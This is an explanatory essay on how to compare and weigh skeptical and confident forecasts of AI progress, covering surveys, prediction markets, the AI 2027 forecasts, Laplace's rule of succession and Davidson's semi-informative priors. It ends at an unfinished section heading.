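# How to weigh skeptical and confident predictions of AI progress

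## What the two sides predict, and how to make their claims comparable

Researchers, companies, survey institutes and forecasting platforms all publish forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, or what effects it will have, by some date. In late 2026 these forecasts lie decades apart. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive during 2027. They work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert forecasts broadly human-level AI in 2050. The two dates differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they are dating different events under different conditions. Anyone who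 wants to draw a probability from such forecasts first has to correct for the differences in events and conditions.

In this debate, a *skeptic* expects AI capabilities or their effects to grow more slowly than in the fastest prominent forecasts. A *fast-progress forecaster* expects AI to match or pass human experts at most intellectual work within a few years. Much of their argument is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at human level. That definition is loose, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, anyone who adopts it still has to decide which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

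Researchers can disagree widely about AGI even when they are given the same written definition. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, the publication Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible.

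### Early or late, sure or unsure

A forecast has a direction, early or late, and a spread, which is how widely it distributes probability over possible dates. The everyday labels "confident" and "skeptical" mix the two by implying that skeptics are less certain than enthusiasts. Someone who holds that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at virtually every mental task) will never come puts a probability near zero on every future year, which takes at least as much certainty as predicting that it will arrive in 2027. The title of computer scientist Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* is, read literally, a forecast of this kind.

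Forecasters who expect fast progress can be unsure too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than even. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028, and he tells his readers to plan for both outcomes.

The institute's date of 2050 also has a wide range around it. Its experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, they put 25% on a date by 2039 and 75% on a date by 2065. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.25 gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is within thirteen years. This estimate is rough because the two figures are medians of separate answers, but a reader who sees only the 2050 date would miss that chance.

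Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both components in the same panel. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. One question asked about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). (On the account of the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, it has since happened.)

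Whether a narrow forecast is justified depends on the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. *Superforecasters*, who take part in several AI surveys, are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

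A forecaster starts with a *prior*, the probability of a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and updates it to a *posterior*, the probability afterward. To update, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. For example, a forecaster who gives fast progress a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, may see a result that is three times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. Some forecasters base part of their prior on a *biological anchor*, an estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. They measure training computation in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and speed in FLOP per second.

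### Capability, feedback and the economy

The two sides also argue about several things at once. The most obvious is what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasters track this with tests, and two measures come up often. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series, for software tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score that the institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Both measures can depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test.

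The groups are only a few years apart on tests of this sort. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds for 2030 or earlier, the median superforecaster for 2028 and the median member of the public for 2037. But people who agree on benchmarks can still disagree about human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, a start-up with longer timelines. A crucial disagreement between them is how much a benchmark score reveals about progress toward human-level AI.

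Feedback is a separate question about how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. Forecasters call a very fast version of this an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project sets the threshold at the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

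Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading laboratories. Later figures support more than one reading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026 and that 26% of its research and development ran with only high-level human supervision by August. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own research in November. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its employees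 use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. A company can automate most of its coding and still speed up much less than that share suggests if something other than coding limits its progress.

The economy may change at yet another pace. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks those who predicted rapid AI improvement have clearly been right, which makes the absence of visible growth and job losses more puzzling to him. Even forecasters who assume AGI disagree about its economic effects. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 35 people have estimated world economic growth five years after AGI. Their median is 7.4% a year, with a range from 3.4%, which is ordinary for a good year, to 11.6%, which would be unprecedented for the world as a whole.

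The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. A person can therefore expect fast progress in capability, be undecided about feedback and expect slow economic change without contradiction.

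### The main positions

Of the carefully documented forecasts, the AI Futures Project's predicts the fastest progress. The group argues that AI already speeds up AI research by a measurable amount, that the speed-up is growing, and that different ways of extending the trend give similar dates. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate, among other things, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, staff estimates of their own productivity, and models' "research taste", or judgement about experiments. Their median dates for SAR range from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods share some inputs, especially a METR report on Anthropic that was the main reason the group moved its forecast to 2027, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), its term for AI able to automate all white-collar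 work, arrives before 2028.

Laboratory leaders base their predictions on what they see from the inside, including unreleased models and how their own researchers use them. In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, as NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish is more guarded, and told readers of the METR report that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. Leaders also have something to sell, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims may be made with marketing in mind. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders were warning of, though either group could be wrong.

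The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which focuses on the gap between inventing a technology and using it. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, lists the theses it rejects, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. According to the reply, the essay predicts that safety concerns will delay the use of AI for a very long time, perhaps decades. A reader can accept the first thesis and reject the other two. Hospitals and courts may adopt AI slowly while AI companies, which have strong reasons to use their own products, adopt it immediately.

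Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, object mainly to the method. Marcus has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, and he has long argued that neural networks by themselves do not reason reliably. LeCun holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that reaching it will take a different design. In their strongest form, these claims are about how to build human-level AI and don't predict when it will arrive. Both men could be right about language models, and human-level AI could still come early if someone found what is missing next year. Many researchers seem to hold a similar view. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already exists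 or will within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers.

Williams calls his view "responsible AI scepticism". He splits the case for fast progress into three claims: recursive self-improvement within a few years, superintelligence soon after, and a transformed world very shortly after that. He accepts that AI is heading in this direction and disputes only the speed and scale. He thinks self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and the changes to the world may be more gradual. He also grants that no skeptical argument he knows of is decisive, and concludes that skeptics must allow that the other side may be right.

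This kind of skepticism rests partly on factual claims. Mother Jones lists several: recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue, most measurements come from simulated tests, and greater skill at AI research might not be enough to set off a runaway process.

### Restating a claim

Few of these statements can be compared as they stand. To make one comparable, a reader has to specify the event, the threshold at which it counts, the date, the probability, the conditions, and who decides whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel works this way. Wladawsky-Berger quotes one of its questions, about when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, which someone can check by counting trips.

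Public statements tend to leave out one or more of the six. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. One listener might take that to mean 5% and another 40%. Sometimes the event itself is unclear. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi complains that some people who talk about losing control of AI mean human extinction, while others mean something much milder.

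Clark wrote that he now thinks it "more likely" that full RSI will "become possible in 2027". This claim needs restating before it can be compared with others. The event should be a company actually achieving full RSI, because nobody can observe that it has become possible. "Full" needs a threshold. Clark relied partly on a test called TasteVal, which covers designing experiments and reading their results but not choosing the problem, so the restatement has to say whether humans may still choose the problems. The claim also lacks a probability. "More likely" could mean more likely than not, more likely than in 2028, or more likely than he used to think, and the second is compatible with a probability of 25%.

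The claim could be restated as a forecast that, by 31 December 2027, at least one company will have trained a model that beats its predecessor on the ECI, with AI systems choosing and carrying out all of the research and humans only approving budgets and releases. The forecast would apply only if no company or government deliberately slows development. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records would decide whether the event had happened, and the answer would be no if none had confirmed it by June 2028. Clark would have to supply the probability. Until he does, a reader can work through the consequences at both 25% and 55%.

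One skeptical claim is that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, on which current AI models rest) is "hitting a wall". Marcus used the phrase as the title of an essay in 2022, and Williams cites confident predictions of this kind as something responsible skeptics avoid. The claim has no date or threshold, so its defenders can always say the wall is a little further on. A testable version would be that the best ECI score published by Epoch AI will rise by less than half as much over 2027 and 2028 together as it did over 2025 and 2026. This prediction would apply only if spending on training compute keeps growing at least as fast as before, since a halt for lack of money would not be evidence about the method. The skeptic would again need to state a probability.

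A restatement of a prediction is fair if the person who made the original claim would accept it before the result is known. Marcus could fairly object that he was writing about reliability and reasoning, and that benchmark totals miss the point. In that case, the prediction should be about an error rate on some agreed kind of work. He and his critics would also have to agree in advance whether a network counts as deep learning alone when its harness lets it call a calculator or a proof checker. Clark might also object to the wording above.

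### The most likely year and the middle year

On one reading, Clark's sentence gives the *mode* of his forecast, the single most probable year. Surveys usually report the *median*, the date with half of the probability before it and half after. AI forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 7% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The forecaster could truthfully give a journalist either year.

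Mixing up modes and medians has caused confusion. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most probable year (the mode) and because changing it would have been inconvenient. In January 2026, news reports compared that 2027 date with the group's new estimate of the early 2030s for fully automated coding. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project objected that *The Guardian* and other papers had overstated the shift by comparing old modes with new medians. Kokotajlo did write, however, that his group's timelines had lengthened a little.

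The November 2026 forecast is a stronger claim than the scenario's title. Lifland and colleagues now say that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027, which means they put more than half the probability on 2027 or earlier. Lifland's median was previously about 2030.

### How far the definition moves the date

The table lists the main current forecasts in order of date. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys published AI researchers, appears twice because it asks about the same future in two ways. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. The two Metaculus medians date from late October 2026. The criteria for the easier Metaculus question come from *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*. Those for the harder one come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market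 copy of the question.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, SAR | A company would rather keep the AI and no human researchers than the best humans and no AI | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a test of everyday reasoning and a school mathematics exam, and explores an Atari game | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
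| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on expert questions and programming problems | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio, all tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 | Year in which the probability reaches 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | Only if it happens before 2100 |
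| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio, all occupations | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | Year in which the probability reaches 50% |

Two of the rows come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. AI Impacts got 2042 when it asked about all tasks and 2098 when it asked about all occupations. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also take over every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts says that the reason for the difference is unclear and that wording and definitions may contribute. So neither year precisely measures what researchers believe. Changes between survey rounds are easier to trust than the dates themselves, since the questions stay nearly identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes. Who answers also matters. About 10% of the researchers invited replied,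 and AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

The harder Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, so an AI could automate all of AI research and still fail because its robotic hands aren't good enough. A robot could also pass before AI research is automated. The easier question requires, among other things, that a system explore 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less practice than 100 hours of human play. Laboratories have little commercial reason to try this, so the median may partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to try. At the end of October, the lower end of that question's range was already a month in the past. Some forecasters must think the event has happened but hasn't yet been recognized, or else they haven't updated their old forecasts.

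The rows also differ in who decides whether the milestone has been reached. A confident, credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve the harder Metaculus question, and without one, a three-person committee can decide. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI exists once more than half of its panelists agree that it does, so panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to agree should give later dates. SAR depends on a choice between all of a company's AI and all of its researchers, which no company has to make in practice.

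Conditional forecasts can be converted to unconditional ones, at least roughly. The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts consider 80% likely. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% they give for 2050 and the 75% they give for 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The AI Futures forecast can be converted in a similar way. Suppose that SAR in 2027 has a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that a deliberate slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so the outcome the forecast calls "likely in 2027" is slightly less likely than not.

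## Choosing a starting probability before looking at new results

A claim restated with an event, a date and a judge still needs a prior. Two people can agree about a piece of evidence and still reach very different conclusions because their priors differ. Suppose both think a new result is ten times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress. If one starts with a 1% probability of fast progress and the other with 20%, the result moves them to about 9% and 71%. They already agree about the result, so to resolve their disagreement they would have to discuss where the 1% and the 20% came from, not study the result more closely.

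### What makes a claim extraordinary

Skeptics often defend a low starting probability with the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Williams considers it a basic principle of rationality and applies it to the forecast that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years. The rule is arithmetically sound. Someone who gives a claim one chance in a thousand needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach even odds.

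The rule leaves open which claims are extraordinary. "The fastest transformation in history" has almost no precedent, so its prior looks tiny. But a forecaster who expects fast progress can describe much of the same forecast as two more years of a trend that has already lasted several, which is not unusual. Both descriptions are accurate. The prior depends on the *comparison class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a starting frequency. People in this debate mostly use past technologies, past predictions about AI, or the trend of the last few years, and these give widely different priors.

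The rule also works better when applied to one claim at a time. Economies have rarely changed beyond recognition within a decade, which is a good reason to give economic transformation a low starting probability, but a much weaker reason to give one to AI systems automating AI research. A forecast that needs several claims to be true cannot be more probable than the least probable of them, so someone can give the whole forecast 2% and its first step 40%.

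Forecasters who expect no change can also earn a better reputation than they deserve. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year, where the first one arrives after fifty years on average. Until it does, forecasters who put the chance near zero have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. Sempere adds that good short-term forecasters may have unconsciously learned to expect slow change, which may make their longer-term forecasts worse.

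### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest way to estimate a starting probability from history is to count past failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable a sunrise is for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value between 0 and 1 was equally probable. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the first trial.

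People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 years without AGI by 2026, so the rule gives a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for the next year. The chance of failure in every one of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. In general, after *n* failures the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

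*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known criticism and repair of this calculation. Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Those figures are implausibly high given how long ambitious research projects take, and the excess optimism at the start still inflates the estimate today. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%. The choice matters far less after a long run of failures. After 840 failed months, the chance of success in the next ten years is 12.5%, almost the same as after 70 failed years.

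Davidson fixes this by choosing the starting chance from experience. His *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds, and his central value is 1 in 300. Each year of failure then lowers the annual chance only a little, to 1 in 370 after 70 years. The chance of success in the ten years from 2026 is about 2.6%. It rises to about 5.6% with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 and falls to about 0.9% with 1 in 1,000.

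Skeptics often say that researchers have promised thinking machines for seventy years without delivering one. Under the 1-in-300 rule, seventy years of failure had a probability of 81%, so they reduce the annual chance of success by only about a fifth. Under Laplace's original rule, the probability was just 1.4%, so the same failures are strong evidence against that rule. Someone who trusted the two rules equally in 1956 should now give Laplace's less than 2% of the weight. But under a rule starting at 1 in 1,000, the probability would have been 93%, which is close to 81%, so the long wait is weak evidence about whether AGI is a hard problem or an extremely hard one. Davidson similarly concludes that anyone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed that AGI was probably hundreds or thousands of years away even in 1956.

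Davidson based the 1 in 300 on four comparison classes, though he calls all the arguments fairly weak. He finds the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build most informative. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, then lowers his estimate because the list leaves out fields that failed. Technologies that transformed work and society suggest a chance below 1 in 130 a year, but he counts only two of them. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, provide the best data but probably resemble AGI the least.

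### Counting compute or research effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research because far more people work on AI now than the handful who did in 1957, and they have vastly more computing power. A forecaster can instead treat each doubling of training compute, or of all the research effort so far, as a trial.

In the formula above, this changes the result because the probability depends on the number of trials ahead relative to the number behind. The doubling counts in these examples are invented. If compute has doubled 70 times since 1956 and will double every six months for the next ten years, there are 20 trials ahead, and Laplace's rule gives 20/91, or 22%, instead of 12%. If total research effort has doubled 10 times and will double twice more, the rule gives 2/13, or about 15%. But if investors lose patience and compute doubles only three times in the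 decade, the chance falls to about 4%.

Davidson used finer trials, each a 1% increase in total researcher-years or in the compute behind the largest systems, and adjusted the first-trial probability to fit. His estimates for AGI by the end of 2036, made with information up to 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
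| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, on the view that earlier failures are weak evidence. (The next section covers priors taken from the brain.) Davidson's overall estimate gave each kind of trial a 30% weight and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. This produced about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. His central figure for 2100 was only 20%, so the method isn't biased toward predicting AGI soon.

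A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining Davidson's report, calls the approach useless because no clear "first trial" ever took place. That is a fair complaint about the vocabulary, but the probability can be restated in years. With Davidson's preferred settings, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means even odds of success within the first 299 years. A critic who dislikes trials can instead estimate how long AGI should have seemed likely to take in 1956, and do the rest of the calculation from there.

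A more serious limit is that the method excludes evidence of how close current systems are to the goal. It counts the years from 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, just like the years from 1971 to 1976. In 2021, Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his near-term figures too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. Lowering them for that reason is harder to justify in 2026.

### Confident dates that passed

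Past predictions about AI are the second comparison class. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

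Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of these predictions in their original context for Open Philanthropy, found that some were over-optimistic but that the over-optimism has been somewhat exaggerated. Simon went on to say in his 1960 passage that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services, so he may not have meant human-level AI in the modern sense. The most extreme quotation, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast. Minsky denied having said it, and the 1970 *Life* article it comes from gets Alan Turing's first name wrong.

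The famous names were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level computing within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. About three in five gave dates that have now passed, but the other forecasts have not yet been proved wrong.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited attempt to go beyond anecdotes. It uses 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. In about a third of the predictions he classed as expert, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and these were similar to the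 rest. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

That last finding, still a popular reason to ignore experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how each prediction was made. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong divided the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups seemed to differ, though the data were sparse.

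How the sample was collected is a bigger problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a later version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists, or a single series of interviews. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it and to be asked about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes the combined predictions too early by on the order of decades. The well-known quotations are also a tiny part of the record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

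A list of failed forecasts is also biased toward short ones, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of forecasters predicted AGI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005, twice as many ten-year forecasts as twenty-year forecasts would have failed, and no thirty-year forecasts. Someone who studied only the failures would think the forecasters were more optimistic than they were, because many of the longer forecasts hadn't yet had time to fail. Moreover, until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proven too early but not too late.

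The fifteen predictions all failed because AGI had not arrived by 2012, so they are not fifteen separate pieces of evidence. That fact is already included in the calculation for Laplace's rule. A reader who gets a low probability from the rule and then lowers it again because Simon and Good were wrong has counted the same seventy years of evidence twice. The record does justify a wider spread around whatever date someone thinks most likely.

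The complaint that AGI is always twenty years away is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. AI Impacts found that public predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. Forecasters may be ignoring new developments, but a sensible prior can produce the same pattern. Under Laplace's rule, the median wait after 70 years of failure is another 71 years, and each further year of failure lengthens it.

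### Confident denials that failed

Skeptics have also made mistaken predictions. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence would conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. Muehlhauser notes that Taube never seems to explain why the theorem would stop a machine but not a brain. Taube also held that translation requires an intuition that computers can't have, but computers now translate routinely.

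Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, is harder to score. His critics remember him for declaring things impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in the report he made clear that he meant computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Muehlhauser, who expected to side with the critics, concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about those methods, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's forecast succeeded on that narrow reading, but much of it failed as a claim about computers in general, so a scorer can count him as right or wrong by choosing the reading.

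Later surveys contain errors in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but Asterisk dates this to 2021. They also expected software to beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* by 2020, which had not happened by the time of the comparison. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews recalls thinking that several acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. A decade later, he considers that judgment a mistake.

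This list is as one-sided as the other. A claim that a machine will never do something can be proved wrong but never confirmed. Anyone who looks for failed denials or missed dates will find them, but neither search counts the people who were right and never quoted. A usable error rate requires every forecast of a given kind, including the dull ones, and a rule for scoring each. Older forecasts seldom allow this. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. Forecasts made since 2022 have clearer questions, and a later section scores them.

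### Extending the recent trend or returning to the older one

The third comparison class is the recent trend, and the main choice is how far back to look. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. METR's time horizons have also grown faster. Williams cites a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and of three to four months since 2024.

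The doubling time makes a large difference over two years. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a skilled human eight hours. If that task length doubles every seven months, it will reach about 86 hours, or two working weeks, after two years. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 512 hours, about three months of work, and if it doubles every three months, it will reach roughly a working year. The seven-month figure covers the years since 2019, including the fast ones, so it doesn't measure the old pace alone.

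Those who expect a return to the older pace can cite *regression to the mean*. An unusually good result is usually due partly to luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. This argument works well when the average is stable and the deviation is noise, but less well if something lasting changed in 2024. A better training method might keep the pace high for as long as it produces gains, while a burst of spending would do so only as long as spending kept growing. We can't tell from the statistics which explanation is right, so someone who predicts a return should say which cause will weaken, and someone who predicts that the faster pace will continue should say which will last. Both extrapolations also leave out the possibility that progress could speed up again.

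A reader with no opinion on the causes can apply Laplace's rule to the trend itself. About 31 months passed between April 2024 and November 2026. If the faster pace held throughout, the chance that it breaks within the next 24 months is 24/56, or 43%. This is probably too high because, as Davidson pointed out, the rule starts by assuming a 50% chance of a break in the first month, but it is still a useful check for anyone who thinks either outcome is obvious. With a 57% chance of the faster pace and a 43% chance of the older one, the expected two-year rise in the ECI is about 24 points. It is better to report the two cases separately, 30 points at the faster pace and 16 at the older one, because neither side expects the average.

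### Stating the prior as a range

No single comparison class is the correct one, so a reader can give each a probability and a weight, as Davidson did with his different kinds of trial. The example below does this for AGI by the end of 2036. The first probability is the ten-year figure from the 1-in-300 rule, and the second is Davidson's central estimate for compute, which is now several years old. The third probability and all the weights are invented for illustration. A trend in test scores doesn't give a date for AGI by itself, so the reader has to judge how likely AGI would be if the trend continued.

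| Comparison class | Chance of AGI by end of 2036 | Skeptic's weight | Fast-progress forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies, counted in years | 3% | 60% | 10% |
| Growth in compute | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Trend since 2024 continues | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Weighted total | | 12% | 41% |

The two people in the table accept the same three probabilities, but their totals differ by almost 30 points because they assign different weights. Every ten points of weight that the skeptic moves from past technologies to the recent trend adds nearly six points to the skeptic's total. If both people lowered the 60% to 30%, their totals would be 9% and 23%. When a forecaster publishes the weights as well as the total, readers can see which of these judgements they reject.

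Sempere suspects that in AI the true hypothesis is often missing from everyone's list, as when most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A reader can allow for this by reserving 10% of the weight for a class nobody has thought of, whose chance of AGI could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The skeptic's prior then runs from 11% to 21% and the other forecaster's from 37% to 47%. An honest range covering both would be 11% to 47%, depending mainly on how much weight the trend since 2024 gets.

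The stated prior also needs a cut-off date. If it includes the trend up to November 2026, the results in that trend are already counted, and only later results or a different kind of evidence should change it.

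## Using the brain's computing power to date machine intelligence

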